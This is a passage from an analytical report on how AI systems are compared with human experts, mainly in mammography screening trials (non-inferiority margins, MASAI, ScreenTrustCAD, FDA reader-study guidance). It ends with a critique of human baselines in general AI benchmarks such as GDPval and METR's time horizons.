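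These are not predictions for any particular product, because real ROC curves have different shapes. A system can lose 0.05 of AUC at false-alarm rates that no clinic would use and still find just as many cancers in practice. It can also have a higher AUC and find fewer cancers, as the AI's results in the first PERFORMS study suggest. AUC alone therefore can't show whether the loss is acceptable.

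It is clearer to set separate margins for sensitivity and specificity at the threshold a hospital will use. Losing five points of sensitivity would then mean three more missed cancers among the 10,000 women, and losing five points of specificity would mean recalling about 500 more healthy women. The two margins need not be equal. A margin can also apply directly to a patient outcome, as in MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with a margin for cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

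### How the margin affects the size of a study

A narrower margin requires more readers and cases. In Hillis and Schartz's rule for planning a non-inferiority study, the margin plus the expected advantage of the new method acts as the effect size. If researchers choose a margin of 0.03 in AUC and expect the new method to be 0.02 better, they need about as many readers and cases as they would to detect a difference of 0.05 in an ordinary study.

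The table applies the rule to the aortic tear data described earlier, with eight radiologists and an 80% chance of success. The 134 comes from Hillis and Schartz, and the other figures are approximations from their formula.

| Margin | Expected advantage | Effect size | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | about 60 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 134 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 134 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | about 650 |
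| 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 | no number is enough |

In the last row, the new method is slightly worse than the old one but well within the margin. Eight radiologists are too few to show this, however many patients there are, because adding patients doesn't average out the differences between radiologists.

These numbers are for comparing two kinds of scan. Comparing people with an algorithm would need different numbers, but the same rule applies. Developers may be tempted to overestimate the AI's advantage, which would make the planned study too small. They may also be tempted to widen the margin, because going from 0.03 to 0.05 can reduce the number of patients needed by about 500.

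### Convenient margins and careless studies

Critics of non-inferiority trials suspect that researchers often choose wide margins. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered trials, raises the possibility that they do so to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. Regulators have sometimes accepted wide margins too. In the 1990s, the FDA usually accepted a margin of 20 percentage points when the better of two antibiotics worked in 70% to 79% of patients. European guidance from 1997 proposed a margin of 10 points.

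Researchers also copy margins from earlier studies. The protocol *Ultra-low dose of rituximab in rheumatoid arthritis* takes its margin of 0.6 on a disease activity scale from three earlier trials, none of which clearly explained it. The researchers then looked for their own reasons, and noted that 0.6 is both the scale's measurement error and half the drug's effect compared with a placebo.

A non-inferiority margin of 0.05 seems to have become habitual in studies of mammography AI. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* (van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) used it for AUC, sensitivity and specificity. The AI system had an AUC of 0.840 on three-dimensional mammograms, against an average of 0.833 for 18 radiologists, and the paper called it non-inferior. Judging by the *p*-value of 0.81, the confidence interval for the AI's lead ran from about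 −0.05 to 0.06. The lower end was almost exactly at the margin, so with a margin of 0.04 the AI would not have been shown to be non-inferior.

Conventional labels for effect size can also obscure a lot of harm. Taib and colleagues designed their PERFORMS study to detect a "medium-sized effect" on sensitivity, which they defined as an odds ratio of 3.5. If the average reader misses 10% of cancers, as they assumed, an AI that was worse by that odds ratio would miss 28%. Their results were precise enough to rule out much smaller differences, but a study that could only just detect an effect of that size would provide little evidence about safety.

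The European draft says that researchers who can't afford a study with a defensible margin should acknowledge that they can't demonstrate non-inferiority to the expected standard, rather than invent an achievable margin. A developer could still publish the interval, and readers could apply their own margin.

Carelessness in running a trial is harder to detect than a wide margin. In an ordinary trial, mistakes usually make it harder to find a difference between treatments, so researchers have a strong reason to avoid them. In a non-inferiority trial, they can help the new treatment pass by making the two treatments look alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly finding non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

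Reader studies have their own versions of this problem. With the imperfect reference standard described earlier, which was right 95% of the time, differences in sensitivity plus specificity shrank by a third. A machine that was seven points worse on that measure would appear less than five points worse, and could pass with a margin of five. Including cases that everyone gets right also shrinks the differences. Bored or hurried readers lower the human baseline itself. If one reader in ten rated the images at random and the rest had an AUC of 0.85, the average would fall to 0.815, and a machine 0.035 worse than the other readers would match it without using any of the margin.

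Drug regulators therefore ask whether a trial had assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference if there was one. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to the subject, notes that non-inferiority trials have no internal check on this, and that European regulators prefer to add a placebo group where that is ethical. AI researchers could similarly add a comparison group known to be worse than the experts, such as trainees or an outdated program, at no risk to patients. If the study failed to distinguish this group from the experts, a finding that the new system was non-inferior would mean little.

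The experts in the study must also perform about as well as they do at work. The FDA similarly requires researchers in drug trials to show that the established drug was probably as effective in the trial as in the past. In a reader study, researchers could compare the readers' scores with records of their clinical performance or with results from earlier studies.

### Three steps of 0.05

If each new system only has to be non-inferior to the last accepted one, small losses can add up, even when each study is careful and its margin is sensible. Medical researchers call this bio-creep. In the example below, experts have an AUC of 0.90, and each system's AUC is lower than its comparator's by the full margin of 0.05. The last column uses the same bell curves as before.

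| Reader | Compared with | AUC | Total loss | Cancers found at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | | 0.90 | | 70% |
| System A | Experts | 0.85 | 0.05 | 57% |
| System B | System A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 46% |
| System C | System B | 0.75 | 0.15 | 37% |

System C finds about half as many cancers as the experts, even though its developer could link it to them through a series of comparisons, each with a "non-inferior" result.

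This worst case is very unlikely in well-run studies. A system that is worse by exactly the margin passes only 2.5% of the time, so three in a row would pass about once in 64,000 attempts. Smaller steps are a more realistic danger. If each system is 0.03 worse than the last and the studies are large, with a standard error of 0.01, each system has a 52% chance of passing, and all three pass 14% of the time. The third is 0.09 worse than the experts and would almost certainly fail a direct comparison with them.

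Drift also requires each new system to be worse than the last. Developers usually try to improve their products, but a developer might accept a small loss of accuracy for a cheaper or faster system. Comparison with an earlier product is also common. In the US, many medical devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine treatments, recommends basing margins for drugs at least partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials. The equivalent for AI would be to compare every new system with the experts, or to subtract what earlier systems have lost from the margin. If System A may have lost 0.03, the next system would be allowed to lose only 0.02. Regulators could also keep a secret set of cases with expert readings and test every product on it, although they would have to replace the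 cases from time to time as medicine and imaging changed.

### A fixed goal instead of a comparison

Another way to prevent drift is to require a fixed score. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) did this in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The system, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic damage and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. Before the trial, the researchers set goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the system's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had more detailed images.

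| Measure | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The FDA authorised the system in 2018. Its specificity was clearly above the goal. Its measured sensitivity was also above the goal of 85%, but the interval started below 85%, so the true value could be lower. If 85% had been an expert's score, known exactly, the system would have been non-inferior with a margin of four points but not three. Even with a fixed goal, someone must therefore decide how certain the result must be, because it is much easier for the measured score to reach the goal than for the whole interval to lie above it.

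With a fixed goal, researchers don't have to recruit readers, so they avoid the uncertainty of sampling people, and careless readers can't lower the standard. Researchers can also hold every later product to the same goal. A fixed goal also suits a clinic with no eye specialist, where the choice may be between the system and no examination.

The disadvantage is that the score depends on the patients. Because of spectrum bias, the same system could fail a goal of 90% sensitivity if many cases are borderline and pass it easily if few are. Having experts read the same cases as the machine gives some protection against this, because difficult cases usually lower both scores. The IDx-DR trial did not compare the system with eye doctors examining the same patients, so we can't tell from it whether the doctors would have reached 85%.

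A fixed minimum also has to be justified, just as a margin does. If a regulator sets the minimum by subtracting an allowance from experts' past results, it has set a non-inferiority margin without calling it one. Requiring both a fixed minimum and a comparison with experts on the same cases would make up for some of the weaknesses of each. The minimum keeps the standard from falling with each new product, and the experts' scores show whether the cases were too easy.

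## From equal accuracy in a test to acceptance in use

If an AI system passes a well-run non-inferiority study, the result only partly supports its developer's conclusion that the system can replace a radiologist or work alongside one. The conclusion also depends on premises that need other kinds of evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The system is about as accurate as the readers on the test cases | A reader study with a sound reference standard and margin |
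| It would do as well on a hospital's own patients and equipment | A comparison with the hospital's own readings of consecutive patients |
| It will stay as accurate when the software or scanners change | New tests after each change, and monitoring in between |
| Doctors who use it, or who check what it flags, decide at least as well as doctors do now | Reader studies with and without the system, then trials in working clinics |
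| Patients end up no worse off | Randomised trials that follow patients over time |

A system can meet the top condition but fail any of the others. Radiologists might ignore its correct warnings or trust its wrong ones. The same problems can arise even when AI replaces a radiologist, because other doctors usually decide what to do about the cases it flags.

### What the FDA asks of detection software

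US regulations require the makers of some software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, including mammograms, to show that doctors perform better with it than without it. Good accuracy by the software alone is not enough. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommends how to show the improvement in doctors' performance, and separate FDA guidance covers the software's standalone accuracy.

Standalone accuracy can also be a poor guide to how much doctors will benefit from using an AI system. The system in the study with 101 radiologists outperformed most of them by itself. But *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes another study in which radiologists who used the same system raised their AUC only from 0.87 to 0.89.

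Products approved in Japan show a similar mismatch. The *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* describes one program that found only 67.7% of lung nodules by itself, with almost two false alarms per patient, yet raised the AUC of 20 US radiologists from 0.744 to about 0.79. Another found 96.5% of aneurysms by itself but raised doctors' scores on a similar measure by slightly less, from 0.717 to 0.751. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but neither benefit would have been easy to predict from the standalone result. Only 12 of the 20 products in the review had been tested with doctors.

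The control group usually reads without the device, but if the software is meant to act as a second reader, the FDA also accepts double reading by two clinicians as the control. Manufacturers can also compare a new device directly with one already on the market. Both sides of any comparison should use the same cases, or at least cases from the same population.

In a sequential study, each doctor reads a case alone and then again with the software's marks. Any improvement could come partly from the extra time, or from doctors making less effort on a first reading they know they can revise. To discourage the latter, the FDA suggests withholding the software on some randomly chosen cases and not telling doctors which ones until they have finished the unaided reading. In a crossover study, doctors read half the cases with the software and half without, then swap conditions at least four weeks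 later, when they are less likely to remember the images. This design separates the two conditions better but adds variation between sessions.

The guidance also discourages manufacturers from testing a retrained program on old test cases, because developers can gradually fit a program to a test set even if they never train on it directly. Manufacturers who want to reuse cases should:

- draw them at random from a growing collection and retire outdated images;
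- limit how often each case can be used;
- recruit new readers for each study;
- keep a log of access, and let developers see only summary results;
- report results separately for new and reused cases.

If a program does much better on the reused cases, its developers may have tuned it to them.

The FDA's list of possible biases includes most of those described in earlier sections, such as spectrum and verification bias. The FDA also warns about studies that deliberately include many difficult cases. If the software helps most with those cases, the study will exaggerate how much it helps in ordinary work. The FDA allows such studies but advises against selecting cases based on how the software performed on them.

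In July 2026, the FDA still listed the September 2022 version of the guidance as final. The guidance doesn't apply to software that makes diagnoses or sorts patients by urgency, so it offers no route to approval for a program that reads scans on its own.

Even a reader study that includes the software can be misleading. Older mammogram detection programs spread widely in the US after the FDA cleared them in the late 1990s. In a comment on an article by the cardiologist Eric Topol, someone who identifies as an author of a 2007 study of these programs recalls that early reader studies suggested the software improved accuracy. Large studies of routine practice then found no improvement, and the 2007 study linked the programs to worse performance.

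### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested AI in working clinics. It randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported how many cancers each group's screening found. AI-supported screening had three steps:

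1. A commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. After reading the image, they turned on marks that showed suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

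Sixteen radiologists took part. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. In both groups, they could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

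| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

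AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. But finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that women benefit, because some cancers would never have caused harm. The rate of interval cancers is a better test, since these cancers are usually found through symptoms and include ones that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

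The researchers had set a margin of 20% more interval cancers, which at the control group's rate would mean one extra for about every 2,800 women screened. They planned for 100,000 women so that they could test this margin. The AI group's measured rate was 12% lower than the control group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41). The confidence interval extended to 18% higher, so the AI group narrowly passed.

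Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, with specificity at 98.5% in both. The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret because the AI group had about 420 known cancers and the control group about 355, although random assignment should have produced similar numbers. These totals combine the cancers found at screening with the interval cancers implied by the published rates, about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Chance may explain some of the other 65. The rest are probably cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, in which case finding them earlier could be a real benefit, or cancers that would never have caused any trouble.

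The types of cancer found are somewhat encouraging. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Detection of the lowest-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind least likely to become dangerous, did not increase. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), although the trial was not designed to test that difference.

The benefit may have grown as radiologists got used to the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim results for the first 80,033 women, when screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference of about 20%. Working back from these rates gives a difference of about 60% among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the AI better or came to trust it more, but the change could be due to chance.

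*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, concludes that MASAI "confirms the role" of AI-supported reading in future screening. That conclusion is reasonable for programmes like Sweden's, but the trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls few women. Because a radiologist read every mammogram, the trial provides no evidence about AI reading alone.

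### Replacing one of two radiologists

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, tested AI as a replacement for a radiologist. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which used a paired design. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of the same 55,581 women without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

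| Who reads first | Sent for discussion | Recalled | Cancers found | Ratio to two radiologists (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) |
| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 1.08 (1.04 to 1.11) |

The margin allowed a 15% relative loss of detected cancers, which was the difference in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists in an earlier study. All three combinations with AI passed easily. Replacing one radiologist with AI sent 21% more mammograms for discussion, but the discussions removed so many false alarms that recalls fell by 4%.

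The "AI only" result is impressive, with almost as many cancers found and 47% fewer recalls, but it doesn't show how screening would work without doctors, because radiologists still decided on every recall. They also knew when two colleagues had seen nothing wrong with a mammogram that the AI had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the radiologists too ready to dismiss the AI's findings, so that the trial underestimated how many cancers the AI could detect. It may also have made the AI's recall rate look too low, because nobody would have that information in a real AI-only programme.

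A paired trial needs fewer women than a randomised one, because it compares readers on the same mammograms. But the design can't show whether replacing a radiologist changes the number of interval cancers, since every woman in the trial had the benefit of all three readings. Lunit, which makes the AI system, helped pay for the trial but had no role in its design or analysis.

In 2023, the Karolinska Institute replaced one of the two radiologists with Lunit's system in routine screening. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reports that the cancer detection rate then rose and recalls fell, as in the trial, although other changes at the same time could have contributed.

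### The combined results of screening programmes

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the September 2026 review whose accuracy results appear earlier in this report, also combined studies of AI in use. It kept randomised and paired trials separate from studies in which other differences between the groups could explain the result.

| Type of study | Studies | Cancers found with AI, relative to standard reading |
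|---|---|---|
| Randomised or paired | 3 | 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55) |
| Non-randomised | 5 | 1.22 (1.08 to 1.37) |

The first row combines MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study called AI-STREAM, in which detection was 13.8% higher when single radiologists had AI support. All three found more cancers with AI, but the interval for the combined result includes a 17% decrease in detection. The interval is wide because the results differed and three studies are too few to estimate how much such results vary. The reviewers advise against using the average because AI had a different role in each trial.

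The reviewers trust the non-randomised studies less, even though these cover almost 700,000 women and give a narrower interval. The largest, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women in Germany and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI against 5.7 without. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so those who did may have been more skilled or had different patients. Most of the other studies compared a programme before and after it adopted AI, so any other change in that time could have affected the results.

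With AI, recalls fell by about 20% in a Danish programme and a US practice but rose by 13% in a Spanish programme. The reviewers attribute the difference to how each programme set its threshold and settled disagreements between radiologists and AI. Similarly, they say that a programme decides how much reading to save when it chooses which mammograms get only one reader.

The review concludes that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader or to sort mammograms, "not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist". AI systems reading alone missed about one cancer in four at the thresholds used in the studies. The review describes interval-cancer results as still to come because its search ended in December 2025, a month before the MASAI result. That result strengthens the case for AI-supported reading but not for AI reading alone. Randomised trials planned or under way include one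 with 150,000 women in Norway and another with 400,000 in the US.

### Testing people and AI together

Some researchers think it is a mistake to focus on contests between people and AI. In *Position* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI do a task together. Researchers could, for instance, ask many people to write or program with different AI models and compare the results. Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that such tests would be more realistic, would directly measure how helpful a model is, and would encourage developers to build AI that assists people instead of replacing them.

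This argument is partly economic. Benchmarks influence whether developers build technology that complements workers, which tends to make them more productive, or technology that substitutes for them, which can put them out of work. That is a reason to want different benchmarks, but it doesn't make a head-to-head result less accurate.

A stronger objection for a hospital is that the most accurate system may not help its radiologists the most. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers. System A finds 85, of which the radiologist also finds 75. System B finds 75, of which the radiologist also finds 60. If the radiologist acts on every correct warning, they will find 90 cancers with A and 95 with B, because B detects more of the cancers they miss. Yet A would score higher in a head-to-head test. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI found four fewer cancers than the two radiologists, but it found 19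 that neither radiologist had flagged.

People can also correct a system's mistakes. In a study covered by the radiology news site Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Transpara 1.7.1 read three-dimensional mammograms by itself and recalled significantly more women than radiologists did. MASAI used almost the same version on ordinary mammograms, but false positives hardly rose because radiologists rejected many of the findings that the AI flagged. They recalled only 38.9% of the women it placed in its highest-risk group.

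AI can also worsen people's performance. The September 2026 review cites an experiment in which incorrect AI suggestions lowered radiologists' performance, and a reader study in which AI support helped only when the AI was accurate. Testing the AI alone would not detect either effect.

Team tests are slower and more expensive, and their results depend on how skilled people are at working with AI. They also still need a human baseline. MASAI's result can be interpreted only because the control group shows what two radiologists achieve without AI. Ideally, a study would measure people alone, AI alone and both together. If the AI did better alone than with people, their involvement would be making things worse, and comparing the team only with unaided people would not reveal this.

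### Why the system still needs its own test

Software changes faster than trials can evaluate it. MASAI used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and its main result appeared more than three years after the last woman joined. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared version 1.7 with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). Under MASAI's rules, two radiologists would therefore review more of the cancers found at screening. Researchers can't run another trial with 100,000 women for every update, but they can test a new version on stored mammograms fairly quickly.

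Changes at the hospital can also affect an AI system's performance. The September 2026 review describes a UK programme in which the system would have recalled 48.3% of women at the manufacturer's recommended threshold. Local adjustment lowered the recall rate to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. A standalone test can detect such a problem before it affects patients.

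The reviewers recommend that each programme keep a fixed set of its own mammograms with known outcomes and test every new version of the AI on it before use. Between updates, staff can watch for shifts in the AI's scores, which may appear within weeks, whereas a change in cancer detection takes much longer to notice. A programme should also decide in advance what change in recalls or detection would require action.

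Standalone results also help to explain a disappointing trial. If a team finds no more cancers than before, the AI may have missed the remaining cancers, or it may have flagged them and the radiologists disagreed. The remedy for the first problem would be a better program, and for the second, better training or a different way of settling disagreements.

An AI's accuracy matters more as people check less of its work. A radiologist who routinely accepts its answers adds little protection, even if the two did well together in a trial where the radiologist paid attention. If AI had been the only first reader in ScreenTrustCAD, no doctor would have looked at the 94% of mammograms it did not flag. Any cancer among them would have gone unnoticed until it caused symptoms or the next screening found it.

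## Human baselines in tests of general AI systems

Few claims about general-purpose AI are backed by a trial like MASAI. When a developer says that a model works at expert level, the evidence is usually a benchmark and its human baseline, but fewer than half of the papers in the HumanVQA audit reported a baseline. When a paper does report one, readers can ask who took part, which tasks they did, how the researchers combined the results, and which sources of random variation the interval covers, just as they would for a reader study. What the participants were asked to do also matters.

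| What people do | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Take the same test as the model | How far apart the scores are |
| Produce work that graders compare with the model's | How often graders prefer the model's work |
| Complete tasks against the clock | How long the tasks are that a model can do |

### Scores on the same tasks

*TasteVal* sets eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The person or model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code and runs it. The test matches conditions for people and models more closely than most human baselines do. Both get the same agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one processor, and the agent isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. The researchers paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting.

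The main result is a "compute multiplier". If the best expert attempt needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Claude Fable 5.1 (1.72) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (1.60) also did better than the experts, but their intervals include 1, so those leads could be due to chance.

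The multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches a given score. A second measure compares final scores, counted as improvement over a deliberately weak solution. On that measure, Opus 5.5 achieved 1.14 times the expert result (1.01 to 1.31). The same runs could therefore be described as more than twice as good as the experts or as 14% better, depending on the measure used.

The human baseline is the best of about three attempts per task, while the model's result is an average over six runs. This makes the baseline strict, and as with any best-of-*n* baseline, more recruits would have made it stricter. The interval doesn't reflect this dependence on who was recruited, because the researchers resampled the tasks and the model's runs but kept the human attempts fixed. If another group's best attempts had been just 15% more efficient, the interval would have started at 1. The result is therefore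 good evidence that Opus 5.5 beats these experts on problems like these, but weaker evidence about AI researchers in general.

The researchers also tried a harder version of four of the tasks, in which they didn't reveal how they would score the solutions. The multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted this version, so the 0.54 figure compares a model that didn't know the scoring rule with people who did, and is probably too low.

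*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) has seven tasks, each of which is to build an AI agent for a business. The builder has to interview a simulated customer, write the agent and test it. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding assistant. Srivastava and colleagues compared them with Opus 4.8 working alone.

| Task | Two human attempts | Opus 4.8, average of three |
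|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for compliance | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from a customer database | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The model's average is four points below the human average. If the seven tasks are a sample of such work, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from the model being 18 points behind to 10 points ahead. The comparison also depends on which human attempts are counted. The better attempts at each task average 0.66 and the weaker ones 0.49, and the model's average is clearly below the first figure and above the second. With only two people per task, the results for single tasks mean very little. In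 compliance review, for example, the two human scores are further apart than the model's score is from the lower one.

The people had Opus 4.8 to help them, so the study mostly measures what a person adds to that model and can't show how well people would have done without AI. They seem to ask better questions than the models. They got 83% of the relevant requirements out of the simulated customer, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the best model, Opus 5.

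Srivastava and colleagues also treated attempts differently, averaging three successful builds by the model but including every human attempt. This probably made little difference here, since Opus 4.8 produced something they could evaluate in all 42 of its builds with this setup. For a model that often fails to finish, the same rule would hide its main weakness.

### Which piece of work graders prefer

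Much professional work has no obvious score, so OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) relies on graders' preferences. An industry expert and a model do the same task, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a presentation, and graders compare the two results without knowing which is which. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons with experts. In later results, several models passed 50%, which OpenAI treats as parity with the experts, and the best reached roughly 74%.

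A score above 50% is not the result of a non-inferiority test, so it does not prove that a model is no worse than an expert. Ties count entirely in the model's favour, so two equally good experts would each score more than 50% against the other. The table below gives invented results for 220 tasks. The model's lead is its wins minus the expert's, and the last column applies a margin of 10 points.

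| Model wins | Ties | Expert wins | "Wins or ties" | Model's lead in points (95% interval) | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34% | 26% | 74% | 14 (3 to 25) | Yes |
| 24% | 50% | 26% | 74% | −2 (−11 to 7) | Not shown |
| 10% | 64% | 26% | 74% | −16 (−24 to −8) | Not shown |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 55% | −35 (−44 to −26) | No |

In the last row, the model scores above 50% even though the expert wins more than four times as often. A score of 74% probably means that graders prefer the model's work overall, because the expert could be ahead only if almost half of all comparisons were ties. At 52%, the expert could be ahead if just over 4% of comparisons were ties. OpenAI could remove this ambiguity by reporting wins, ties and losses separately, with a margin fixed in advance.

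A non-inferiority margin is also supposed to limit harm, which preferences don't measure. A comparison lost because of dull slides counts the same as one lost because the model got a client's tax bill wrong. Without knowing how often a second expert wins or ties against the first, it is hard to tell whether losing 26% of comparisons is worse than what a client risks by hiring a different expert.

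The graders also add some uncertainty. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, uses GDPval's tasks but grades them with a language model. When the researchers compared three such judges, any two agreed on 72.3% to 77.2% of comparisons, so switching from one judge to another changed the result about a quarter of the time. If some of that disagreement is random, it narrows the gap between wins and losses and makes the weaker side look better than it is.

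### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses people to measure how hard a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
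2. A model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

For a task that takes people a time *t*, the curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, a model would succeed in 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks.

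A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the model is as reliable as a person on two-hour tasks.

A model's horizon depends on how fast the people timed on the tasks work. If METR had hired people who worked twice as fast, every task length and every model's horizon would be halved, with no change in the models. METR's professionals have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without any background in the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knew the project would be faster. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would also be faster.

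The averaging method also affects the baseline. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. METR estimates that using ordinary means would make its average times about 25% longer.

### When only successful attempts count

In METR's original 2025 study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. The failures had no effect on the measured times, even though someone who gives up after eight hours would have needed more than eight hours to finish.

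Suppose five people attempt a task. Three finish, in two, three and four hours, and the other two give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours, but the median for all five people is four hours, because the two who gave up would have taken longer than the others. The usual practice of ignoring failed attempts makes the task look easier than it was. This shortens the time horizon of any model that can do the task, and so tends to understate what models can do.

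METR excluded failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If someone quits after eight hours because the pay isn't worth another afternoon, that time is weak evidence of how hard the task is. In that case, treating every failure as evidence of difficulty would be a mistake, and the best estimate lies somewhere between excluding all failures and counting them all.

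In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the independent analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed attempts into account lengthens models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%. A larger danger is that the people METR hired were all unusually fast or slow. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

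The trend is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variations. An error that makes every task 40% too short affects old and new models alike, so it cancels out when they are compared. An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out, and this could happen if, for example, stronger people did the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

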